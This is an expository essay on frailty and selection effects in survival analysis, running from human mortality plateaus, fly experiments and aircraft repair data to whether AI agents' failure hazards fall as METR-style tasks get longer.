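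A fleet's failure rate can change because the mix of new deployments changes. Suppose 100 hospital deployments fail at 10% a month and 100 school deployments fail at 2%, and every failed deployment is replaced by a similar one. The fleet's rate is 6%. If the vendor adds 600 schools over the next year, the rate drops to 3%, although no deployment has become safer. Separate curves for hospitals and schools would be flat. The mix can also distort a plot by age, because only the earliest customers have reached the highest ages, and they may differ from later ones. Splitting the data by installation date reveals this distortion. Vaupel and Yashin also describe the opposite error, in which death rates fall in every subgroup but the overall rate rises because the high-risk subgroup grows faster.

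Finally, people may stop reporting failures as a system gets older, because users learn to work around a familiar fault or the employee who filed the reports leaves. Suppose identical assistants stay in service after failing, their hazard grows by 2.5% a month, and the chance that someone records a failure shrinks by 2.5% a month. The recorded rate is then flat, although only 41% of failures are recorded in month 36. Auditing a random sample of old and new installations would reveal the gap, as would a comparison with failures that leave a trace even if nobody reports them, such as complete outages.

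### A safeguard that seems to stop working

Randomised experiments don't remove the problem. Vaupel and Yashin consider a trial in which a treatment lowers the hazard of frail people by a constant amount and does nothing for robust people. The difference between the treated and untreated groups shrinks towards zero over time, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the treatment wears off.

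The same thing can happen to a safeguard for AI deployments. Suppose two randomly chosen groups each contain 1,000 deployments, half with a monthly risk of 2% and half with 10%. One group gets a filter that permanently cuts the 10% risk to 6% and leaves the 2% risk unchanged.

| After | Hazard without filter | Hazard with filter | Running without filter | Running with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
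| 0 months | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 months | 4.1% | 3.5% | 534 | 630 |
| 24 months | 2.9% | 3.1% | 348 | 421 |
| 36 months | 2.4% | 2.7% | 253 | 296 |

After two years the filter looks harmful, although it has been equally effective throughout. It has kept high-risk deployments running that would otherwise have failed, and these now raise the average failure rate in their group. The two groups were comparable on the first day, but their makeup has been diverging since. Comparing how many deployments are still running in each group gives the right answer, because these counts reflect everything that has happened since the random assignment. By this measure, the filter has saved 43 deployments after three years.

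Vaupel and Yashin describe a second trial in which everyone has the same hazard but only some people respond to the treatment. Responders make up a growing share of the treated survivors, so the treatment seems to become more effective with time.

Vaupel and Yashin advise researchers to suspect large hidden differences when evidence about individuals doesn't match the population curve, or when a group that starts out worse catches up with or overtakes a better one. They say that how to tell when the differences are large enough to matter remains an open question. Econometricians had already shown that comparing groups can separate selection from changes in individual risk.

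### Comparing groups with different known risks

Economists met the same problem in data on unemployment. People who have been out of work for a long time find jobs at a lower rate, either because long unemployment harms their chances or because the most employable people have already found work. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that researchers can separate these effects if the hazard also depends on something they observe, contrary to an earlier claim that this was impossible.

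Suppose web access doubles an AI assistant's hazard at every age, and a vendor turns it on for a random half of new installations. Assistants without web access fail at a flat 5% a month, as before. With gamma frailty, the ratio of the two population hazards is 2(1 + σ²H)/(1 + 2σ²H), where H is the cumulative hazard at frailty 1 without web access. The ratio starts at 2 and falls towards 1, because web access removes frail assistants faster. The table shows the population hazard of the assistants with web access.

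| Frailty variance | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

Unlike the curve without web access, this curve depends on the frailty variance, σ². The speed at which the two groups converge measures that variance.

The method's most demanding assumption is proportional hazards, which means that web access must multiply each assistant's hazard by the same factor at every age. The data would also match the bottom row if there were no frailty but staff gradually learned to catch errors from the web, so that the factor fell from 2 to 1.1 over three years. The model also requires frailty to be a single multiplier. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) objects that such a multiplier can't represent units whose risks peak at different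 times. For example, one office's assistant may fail in its first weeks because of a bad setup, while another's may fail after a year because the office's documents have changed. The paper describes frailty models as restrictions that make the analysis tractable, not as solutions to the identification problem.

Frailty must also be unrelated to web access at the start, which random assignment takes care of. Without it, cautious customers might both refuse web access and maintain their assistants better, and the comparison would mix the effect of web access with that of maintenance.

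The last condition is that the frailty distribution must have a finite mean. Heckman and Taber show that without a restriction of this kind there are infinitely many solutions. Suppose the two groups fail at flat rates of 5% and 10%, which looks like a doubling of risk with no frailty. The same two curves arise if web access quadruples the risk, each assistant's hazard rises in proportion to its age, and frailty follows a certain distribution with an infinite mean. A finite mean is a reasonable assumption for an AI assistant because its hazard has a ceiling. An assistant that answers 400 requests a day can't fail more than 400 times a day.

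Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, gave a different condition that covers distributions with an infinite mean, but it requires the researcher to know in advance how quickly extremely frail units become rarer as frailty increases. Nobody knows this for AI deployments, so the finite-mean condition is more useful here.

Even when the conditions hold, the estimates may be poor. In simulations that Heckman and Taber describe, a method that assumed no particular form for the frailty distribution recovered the effects of age and of the observed variable fairly well and predicted failure times accurately. But its estimates of the frailty distribution were unreliable. An evaluator could therefore learn whether individual assistants deteriorate without learning much about how they differ. Heckman and Taber also report a case in which precision improves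 only with the logarithm of the sample size. At that rate, going from 1,000 deployments to a million would halve the error.

Failure times give stronger evidence when an observed variable changes at a known time for some units. According to Heckman and Taber, we then no longer have to assume that frailty has a finite mean. Suppose the vendor switches on web access at month 24 for a random sample of the surviving assistants that lacked it. With σ² = 1, their hazard jumps from 5% to 10%, while assistants that have had web access since installation have a hazard of only 5.9%, because selection has already removed more of the frail ones. If there were no frailty and the danger of web access faded as an installation aged, the hazard would jump only to 5.9%. The test can't exclude the possibility that staff learn to catch web errors only by using web access, because the hazard would then also jump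 to 10%. The test also fails if the vendor chooses assistants by how fragile they seem, for example by granting web access only to customers without complaints.

### Watching the same unit fail more than once

Several failure times per unit can replace the observed variable altogether. Honoré (1993), in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells*, proved that no condition on the mean or tail of the frailty distribution is then necessary, as long as the length of one spell doesn't affect the hazard in the next. (A spell is the time from a start or restart to the next failure.)

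The extra information comes from how successive spells are related. Suppose each failed assistant returns to its original condition but keeps its frailty, and first failures still occur at a flat 5% a month. If all assistants are alike, the second spell also starts at a hazard of 5%, however long the first one lasted. If σ² is 1, assistants that failed after one month start their second spell at 9.5%, and those that lasted 36 months start at 1.7%. For σ² = 0.5, the figures are 7.3% and 3.0%. These differences are large enough to detect in ordinary records, even though the distribution of first failure times is the same in all three cases.

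Honoré's result allows the second spell to have a different age pattern from the first. If every restart included the same software update and the update halved everyone's hazard, the method would still work. It can give wrong answers, however, when the repair depends on how long the first spell lasted. A vendor might send its best engineers to the offices whose assistants failed within a week. Those assistants would then last unusually long in their second spell, which would weaken the link between spells and lead the analyst to underestimate the frailty variance. Honoré shows that identification is still possible when one spell affects the next, but the proof again requires observed variables and restrictions on frailty like those of Elbers and Ridder or Heckman and Singer.

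The frailty must also carry over from one spell to the next. If engineers replace the component that made an assistant fragile, its second spell provides little information about its first. The method can't be used when failures are terminal, because each unit then has only one failure time. Evaluators of AI agents can get repeated observations more easily, by running the same task many times.

Repeated spells also let researchers test the model. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used two observations per individual, from data on the labour market and price changes, to test the proportional hazards model's assumption that age, observed variables and frailty multiply one another. They rejected the assumption in their data.

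## Has this explanation held up for people, insects and machines?

Demographers have tested the frailty explanation longest on human death rates, and they still dispute whether those rates level off. Death records can show whether they do, but because each person dies only once, the records provide little evidence of why. Experiments on flies and repair records from aircraft provide better evidence of the cause.

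### People over 105

Gampe (2010), in *Human mortality beyond age 110*, estimated the hazard for 637 people who had reached 110, using data only from countries whose age checks met the highest standard of the International Database on Longevity. Many countries find such people by searching lists of deaths between two dates. These lists leave out anyone still alive at the second date, so the recorded lives are too short on average. Gampe corrected for this by working out the range of ages at which each person's death would have put them on the list. The hazard was flat at about 0.7 a year from 110 to 114, so about half of survivors died each year. Only ten people reached 115, and Gampe drew no conclusion about ages beyond 114.

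*Mortality of supercentenarians* (2021) reached the same broad conclusions using data on 1,219 people. But Gavrilova, Gavrilov and Krutko (2017) reanalysed the original database with different methods and, according to Barbi and colleagues, found that the hazard kept rising exponentially after 110.

*The plateau of human mortality* (Barbi, Lagona and colleagues, 2018) covers all 3,836 residents of Italy who were 105 or older at some point between 2009 and 2015, of whom 2,883 had died by the end of the study. Its model let the hazard grow exponentially after 105 and adjusted for sex and year of birth. The estimated growth rate was 1.3% a year with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is not significantly different from zero, compared with 10.3% a year between ages 65 and 80. With the growth rate set to zero, the hazard for women born in 1904 was 0.645 a year, which is a 47.5% chance of dying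 within a year.

This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because only 415 of the 3,836 people were observed alive at 108 and only 88 at 110. The 95% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from about −2% to 4.6% a year. The result also depends on adjusting for year of birth. Without that adjustment, the estimate is 2.9% with a standard error of 1.4 points, enough to reject a constant hazard at the usual 5% level. Barbi and colleagues have good reason to adjust, because the people observed at the highest ages were mostly born earlier, so leaving out birth year mixes the effect of age with improvements between generations.

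A plateau would also not prove that frailty caused it. Barbi and colleagues consider selection an important contributor, but they mention better care for the very old and evolutionary theories of ageing too. They fitted a flat line to death rates after age 105, not a gamma-Gompertz curve to all of old age.

In their figures, the hazard of women born in 1904 was about 0.015 at age 65 and grew by 10.3% a year until 80. As a rough check, the table extends this hazard in three ways: without frailty, with a gamma-Gompertz curve that levels off at the Italian estimate, and with one that levels off at 1.5.

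| Age | No frailty | σ² = 0.17, limit 0.645 | σ² = 0.07, limit 1.5 | Italian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| 108 | 1.26 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.645 |
| 110 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.645 |

Neither frailty curve fits well. The first has the right limit but is still far below it at age 105. The second has about the right level but rises by nearly 6% a year, which is outside the Italian confidence interval. Gamma frailty bends the curve gradually, so it does not easily produce a flat line that starts at 105.

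This doesn't refute the frailty explanation, because conditions also changed as these women aged from 65 in 1969 to 105 in 2009. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* points out that a historical decline in old-age mortality can make a cohort's death rates appear to decelerate. Such a decline could have bent the curve in addition to any selection.

### Could wrong birth dates create the plateau?

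Newman (2018), in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, argues that the human plateau comes from errors in the records. Suppose a few people are ten years younger than their documents state. They die at the rate of younger people, so they make up a growing share of those recorded as very old. Newman calculated that if 1 in 1,000 members of a French birth cohort had such an error at age 50, more than 13% of those recorded as alive at 100 would be younger than that. The recorded death rate then flattens. (This is also a selection effect, but the hidden difference is a wrong date of birth.)

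Newman also compared the rise in mortality at ages 90 to 95 with the rise at 50 to 55 across 280 populations. The slowdown was smaller where registration of births and deaths was more complete, and it disappeared after adjusting for registration, infant mortality and continent. Newman tested whether selection might instead set in later in countries with good records, because they are also richer and healthier, and found that life expectancy explained almost none of the variation.

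In a second paper, *Plane inclinations*, Newman (2018) added random errors of five and ten years to an exponential curve fitted to the Italian data. Error rates below 1 in 500 were enough to produce a similar plateau. Newman also fitted the earlier, exponential part of the curve over 861 age ranges, and the plateau looked largest with the range Barbi and colleagues had chosen, 65 to 80.

Wachter (2018), a co-author of the Italian study, replied to Newman in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*. In Newman's exponential model, only 64 in a million 100-year-olds live to 110. At the error rates Wachter considers, 1 and 5 per 1,000, about 80% and 95% of the people recorded as 110 would really be 100. Wachter finds this not credible, because Italian officials entered births in chronological order in a separate bound volume for each year, and the researchers had copies of the entries for everyone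 over 110.

This is a strong reply for the 88 people who reached 110. But 90% of the observation time in the Italian study comes from ages below 108, and the researchers collected birth certificates only for people who reached 110. For the others, they relied on municipal registers and on death certificates that give a date of birth. Wachter's arithmetic is also a weaker objection to Newman at these ages, since about 8% or 31% of the records of people aged 105 would be false, depending on the error rate. Checking the original birth entries for a random sample of people aged 105 to 109 would test Newman's explanation directly.

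### Italy, France and a plateau that moves

Later studies have added evidence but have not settled the dispute. The demographer Alvarez and co-authors (2021) analysed more than 13,000 validated records from eight populations and found that the risk of death levels off after age 105 in all of them. *Human mortality at extreme age* found that a constant hazard after age 108 fits the Italian data, the international data and the data on French women.

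In *The question of the human mortality plateau*, Dang, Meslé and colleagues (2023) applied an improved version of the Italian method to 3,789 French people born between 1883 and 1901, but found that the hazard kept rising after 105 in every version of the model. The two French results are compatible if the hazard rises until about 108 and then levels off. Camarda's *Mortality above age 105. New data, new models* presents a larger French dataset of 14,467 deaths, collected partly to resolve this question.

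Patricio and Missov proposed in 2026 that the studies disagree because the plateau has moved to older ages. They fitted the gamma-Gompertz model to men and women in twelve countries, for cohorts born from the mid-19th century to 1910. The estimated age at which the plateau starts rose by an average of a quarter of a year with each later birth year. A study that begins at age 105 might therefore find a plateau in one cohort and a rising hazard in a later one.

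This alone doesn't explain the contrast between France and Italy. The French cohorts were mostly born before the Italian ones, so they should have reached the plateau at younger ages, yet their hazard kept rising. The plateau would also have to start later in France than in Italy for people born in the same year.

The definition of the plateau's start also matters. Patricio and Missov place it where the growth rate of the hazard has fallen to half its original value. In the gamma-Gompertz model, the hazard at that point is only half its eventual limit and still rises by about 5% a year, so a study could find a rising hazard well after that point without contradicting the model.

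Patricio and Missov also tested whether there was any frailty. They gave σ² = 0 its own prior probability, and the data lowered that probability for every cohort. This is good evidence that the recorded curves bend, but the test compares only exponential growth and gamma-Gompertz. It can't distinguish frailty from age errors, which are possible because most of the death records were not individually validated. It also can't distinguish frailty from random wear in people who start out alike, which Finkelstein (2011) describes as another possible cause of a plateau in *On Ordered Subpopulations and Population Mortality at Advanced Age*.

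The frailty explanation predicts that deceleration should move to older ages as mortality falls, because selection then takes longer. In *Revisiting Mortality Deceleration Patterns in a Gamma-Gompertz-Makeham Framework*, Ribeiro and Missov found patterns consistent with this in six countries. To their surprise, the age of deceleration was almost uncorrelated with several measures of longevity, though it was related to life expectancy at birth. They calculated the age of deceleration from a fitted frailty model, so this is more a check of the model's consistency than an independent test.

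Even if the model is right, differences in frailty explain little of the variation in how long people live. Hartemink and colleagues fitted the model, with a constant background risk added, to cohorts from Sweden, France and Italy. Frailty explained 4–5% of the variance in remaining lifespan at age 40 and 7–10% at age 70, and the rest was due to chance. A small spread in frailty can still flatten death rates at the oldest ages, because nearly everyone has died by then.

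### Testing whether the frailty variance is zero

In the gamma-Gompertz model, death rates decelerate only if σ², the variance of frailty, is above zero. Testing this is awkward because standard tests assume that the true value could have been slightly higher or lower, and a variance can't be lower than zero. Böhnstedt and Gampe work out the consequences in a 2019 paper, which is included in Böhnstedt's *Statistical methods for frailty models* (2021).

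If there is no frailty, the death rates in about half of all large samples bend slightly upward at the end by chance, and the best permitted estimate of σ² is exactly zero. In the other half, they bend downward and the estimate is positive. The likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding frailty, is therefore zero half the time and follows the usual chi-squared distribution the other half. This makes the correct threshold for a 5% test 2.71. Using the textbook value of 3.84 gives a 2.5% test, which misses real frailty more often.

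The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common score for choosing between models, has a related flaw that biases it against frailty. It adds two penalty points per parameter, or six for the gamma-Gompertz model. Böhnstedt shows that the right penalty is five if σ² is zero and approaches six as frailty becomes easier to detect. Correcting the score therefore requires knowing σ², which the analyst is trying to find out.

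Böhnstedt also gives an approximate formula for the chance that a 5% test detects frailty in a large sample of n lifespans:

power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − √n·σ²/κ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ/√n is roughly the standard error of the estimated variance. For an 80% chance of detection, σ² must be about 2.5 standard errors above zero. If σ² is half as large, the study needs four times as many lifespans.

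In their 2023 paper, Patricio and Missov tried to detect frailty without hypothesis tests. They subtracted ½(ln σ² + σ²) from the log-likelihood, where σ² is the frailty variance. This pulls small estimates to zero. In simulations, the method wrongly found or missed frailty less than 0.2% of the time, but the true variance was always either zero or at least 0.2. On real data, it agreed with ordinary maximum likelihood in about 96% of 980 populations. The exceptions included Japanese women in 2009, for whom ordinary maximum likelihood gave a σ² of 0.07 with a 95% interval well above zero, while the new method gave zero. For French women born in 1848, the new method found frailty and the ordinary one found nothing significant.

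The new method also has a mathematical problem. As σ² approaches zero, ln σ² falls without limit, so the penalised likelihood rises without limit, whatever the data. Any positive estimate of σ² is therefore only a local maximum, and the result can depend on where the software searches.

The conclusion also depends on the null hypothesis. Barbi and colleagues tested whether the data could reject a constant hazard, while the null hypothesis in Böhnstedt's test is that the hazard grows exponentially. When deaths are scarce, both tests will usually fail to reject, so the same few survivors can seem to support a plateau in one study and no plateau in the other.

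### Flies bred to be alike

Fly experiments can provide large cohorts with known birth dates, and the experimenter can control how much the flies differ. In *Slowing of Mortality Rates at Older Ages in Large Medfly Cohorts* (1992), Carey, Liedo and colleagues followed about 1.2 million Mediterranean fruit flies, or medflies. Death rates levelled off and then fell at the oldest ages. Selection can produce such a fall, but not in the standard gamma-Gompertz model.

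Even Newman accepts some of the insect evidence. Newman thinks rare counting errors might explain the slowdown in the first medfly and *Drosophila* experiments, because researchers counted the flies by hand and the slowdown covered a small part of the lifespan. Later *Drosophila* experiments found plateaus that lasted for most of the adult female lifespan, and Newman considers these well supported and unlikely to come from errors.

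It is harder to tell whether differences between flies cause the plateaus. Curtsinger, Fukui and colleagues (1992), in *Demography of Genotypes*, studied inbred *Drosophila* lines, whose members are nearly identical genetically. Khazaeli, Pletcher and Curtsinger (1998), in *The fractionation experiment*, tried to reduce the differences within their cohorts further. Patricio and Missov list both among the studies in which mortality slowed at older ages. Mortality can therefore slow without genetic differences. But genetically identical flies can still differ in larval nutrition or injuries, so these experiments reduced σ² without bringing it to zero.

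The gamma-Gompertz model makes a more specific prediction than these experiments tested. The plateau is b/σ², so halving the frailty variance should double its height if individual flies age at the same rate as before. Frailty is compatible with a slowdown that persists in more uniform flies, but a plateau that stays at the same height would be evidence against it, provided the experimenter knows how much the variance has fallen.

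Drapeau and colleagues (2000) tried to test this directly by comparing *Drosophila* populations that differed in robustness, and concluded that heterogeneity didn't explain the mortality plateaus. Steinsaltz (2005), in *Re-evaluating a test of the heterogeneity explanation for mortality plateaus*, disputed their analysis. The theory concerns the spread of robustness within a population, and breeding flies that are tougher on average doesn't show whether that spread has grown or shrunk.

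### Aircraft that fail repeatedly

Proschan's 1963 study of air-conditioning failures avoided this difficulty because mechanics repaired the equipment and the aircraft kept flying. His data covered 13 Boeing 720s and a little over 200 intervals between failures, about 16 per aircraft. He could therefore estimate each aircraft's failure rate from its own history instead of inferring differences between aircraft from the shape of the pooled curve.

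Proschan had several intervals between failures for each aircraft, so he could trace the falling pooled rate to differences between aircraft whose own rates looked constant. With only one interval from each, he could not have ruled out that all 13 aircraft were identical and became less likely to fail the longer they ran after a repair.

His study supports only part of the gamma-Gompertz explanation. The individual rates didn't rise, so there was no ageing for selection to offset and no plateau. The evidence that these rates were constant is also limited. With 16 intervals, the standard error of an aircraft's failure rate is about 25%, so a moderate rise or fall in one aircraft's rate could easily go unnoticed.

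For units that can fail only once, such as flies, the strictest test is an experiment that changes the spread of frailty by a known amount, because researchers must use the model to predict the new plateau in advance. The number of false records must also be small compared with the number of survivors, not just the size of the original group. One false record per thousand original members hardly matters while most of the cohort is alive, but if it remains in the data when only one true member per thousand is left, half of the apparent survivors are errors.

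## Why did AI agents seem to fail less as tasks went on?

AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly than it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of failure. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about why. One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. The other is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the success curve flattens for the same reason that the failure rate fell in Proschan's pooled aircraft data.

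### How METR builds a horizon curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Each agent then made about eight attempts at each task, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

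success probability = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In this section h is a length, not a hazard. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls around that point. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Across models, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so β was between about 0.8 and 1.

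When analysts treat success on tasks of length t as survival to time t, their hazard is a rate per minute of human work, because the formula doesn't include the agent's own running time.

The human times used to set task lengths have a censoring problem too. People made 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute, and only 286 succeeded. METR leaves the failed attempts out when it estimates task lengths. One of the method's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but acknowledged that treating a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours would raise the estimated task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises agents' horizons by 28–47%, but changes the speed at which horizons grow from model to model by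 less than 10%.

METR warns on its website, whose latest listed update is from May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR published a newer analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The dispute about hazards is based on the older tasks.

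### From a constant hazard to a falling one

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simpler curve. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

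This model has one parameter instead of two, and it predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison of the two curves.

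Ord explained the exponential curve by saying that long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one fails the task. A chain of independent, equally hard steps would produce that curve exactly. But METR tries to exclude tasks that split easily into independent pieces. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The steps still come one after another, but an agent's chance of passing one may depend on what it learned from the previous one.

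Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The success probability is exp(−(t/s)^p), where s is the scale and p is the shape. The hazard falls with t if p is below 1. Zhao gives Hamilton's estimates of p as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that the hazard probably declines. Ord was convinced because p was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

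The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% horizon. The table compares three curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. With a β of 0.83, METR's curve has the same slope at two hours as the Weibull curve.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, p = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 23 minutes |
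| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.6 hours | 14.8 hours | 28.1 hours |

Both of the other curves predict a higher success rate for the agent than a constant hazard does on very long tasks, and a lower one on short tasks.

Ord reports that in Hamilton's comparison, METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long. The gap in the table is smaller, about a factor of five, because the two curves there have the same slope at the 50% horizon. On short tasks, the failure probability is roughly proportional to t^p on the Weibull curve and to t^β on METR's. A tenfold cut in failures requires tasks 46 times shorter on the Weibull curve and 16 times shorter on METR's, so the gap grows with each further tenfold cut. Ord slightly favoured the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

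More runs of the same tasks wouldn't settle this. In a January note, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. METR had 228 tasks in total. If 2% were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR also warns against treating the 80% horizon as a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it does as well as before on short ones.

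### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The main objection to a falling hazard appeared in a footnote to Ord's 2025 paper. Some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human work. Averaging over them would produce a falling hazard even if each task's hazard were constant, as in the example of the 2% and 10% deployments.

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.2 per human hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 2. The agent succeeds on 48% of one-hour tasks, 34% of two-hour tasks and 22% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, success at two hours would be 48% squared, or 23%. An analyst who reads these success rates as a survival curve finds an average hazard of 0.74 in the first hour, 0.33 in the second and 0.21 over the next two, even though the hazard of each task stays constant.

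The arithmetic is the same as for a human cohort, because a growing share of the agent's successes comes from the easy half as tasks get longer. This happens even though hard tasks don't drop out the way frail people do when they die. The agent attempts every two-hour task from the beginning, whatever happened on the one-hour tasks. The arithmetic also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, a condition whose equivalent a human cohort meets automatically.

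Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, as the GPT-5 results showed. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Part of that correlation comes from task length, since all models do worse on long tasks, but the correlation would be hard to explain if failures were random. So tasks differ in frailty, but how much of the flattening this accounts for is disputed.

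Frailty may also explain the gap between humans and agents. The human curve had a shape parameter of 0.37, which would mean that people's hazard falls faster than an agent's. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the human curve might flatten because it pools people of different ability. Unlike each agent's curve, the human curve averages over people as well as tasks, and this extra variation would lower its shape parameter even if an individual person and an agent failed in the same way.

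Variation between tasks also makes "80% success" ambiguous. Zhao describes an analysis by Moss (2026), who allowed tasks that take humans the same time to differ in difficulty. In that analysis, the success curve for a typical task of a given length differs from the average curve for all tasks of that length, and the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on which curve is used.

For example, suppose an agent's curve for typical tasks has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 2. Suppose also that at every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as hard for the agent as typical tasks 16 times longer, and a third are as easy as typical tasks 16 times shorter. The 50% horizon is two hours both for typical tasks and for all tasks together. But the 80% horizon is one hour for typical tasks and only nine minutes for all tasks together, because the agent often fails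 the hard tasks even when they are short.

The random draw is the relevant case for someone about to give the agent a task without knowing how hard it is, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the horizon this way in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. But the average curve is much shallower than the curves it averages. In the example, fitting METR's formula to the average curve's 50% and 80% horizons gives a β of 0.54, although β is 2 for each of the three kinds of task.

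### METR's curve as a gamma frailty model

METR's formula happens to be a gamma frailty curve. With σ² = 1, the surviving share under gamma frailty, (1 + σ²H)^(−1/σ²), becomes 1/(1 + H). If each task has a Weibull hazard with shape β, so that H = (t/h)^β, the result is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

which is exactly the curve that METR fits. (A gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 is an exponential distribution, so most tasks are easier than average and a few are much harder.) If β is below 1, the hazard within each task falls in this version of the model, and differences between tasks make the average fall faster.

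It would be a mistake to conclude that METR's data reveal a frailty variance of 1. Kwa and colleagues took the logistic form from psychometric testing, where it links a person's ability to the difficulty of a question. It fits their data fairly well, but so would many similar curves. And even if the curve were exactly right, other combinations of hazard and frailty would produce it, as with any single survival curve. Under gamma frailty with any variance σ², the cumulative hazard only has to be

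H(t) = ((1 + (t/h)^β)^σ² − 1)/σ².

The table applies this to a curve with h = 1 hour and β = 0.6, giving the hazard per human hour within a task of frailty 1.

| Human time | Success rate | σ² = 0 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 2 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 70% | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 4 hours | 30% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.14 | 3.75 |
| 16 hours | 16% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 7.80 |

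The success rates are the same for all four variances, but the hazards differ. If tasks are all alike, the hazard falls by a factor of more than 20 between 15 minutes and 16 hours. With σ² = 2 it barely changes over that range, and with σ² = 3 it rises from about 19 minutes on. A developer trying to improve the agent would need to know which column is right, because rising hazards would suggest that errors build up during long tasks, while steeply falling ones would suggest that most problems occur at the start.

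Zhao proves a related result by keeping the Weibull hazard and letting the frailty distribution take any form. METR's curve is then compatible with every within-task shape from β upwards, so it sets only a lower limit on that shape. Every task could have a constant hazard if β is at most 1, which is the case whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues describe 80% horizons as four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which meets this condition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, is almost exactly on the boundary.

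The same limit applies to Hamilton's Weibull fits. An observed shape of 0.6 means that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. The evidence that changed Ord's mind in 2026 is therefore compatible with the model Ord proposed in 2025, as long as the constant rate differs from task to task.

Zhao's version allows a within-task shape above β only if the frailty distribution has an infinite mean. An infinite mean would be implausible for deployed assistants, but a benchmark can contain tasks that an agent has no chance of completing, and these have, in effect, infinite frailty. The gamma distributions in the table have finite means, but with them the hazards within tasks are exactly Weibull only when σ² is 1.

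All of these calculations also treat a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer task. METR's success rates can't confirm that, because each task has only one length.

### How much depends on the fitted curve?

In March 2026, METR revised its own fits to correct a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that pulls fitted slopes towards zero. Too strong a penalty makes the curves too shallow, so the hazard seems to fall faster than it does. Barry's 2026 research note for METR examined other curves and other ways of fitting them, and simulated the effect of errors in human task times. Nguyen and Fithian and Zhao both discuss the note.

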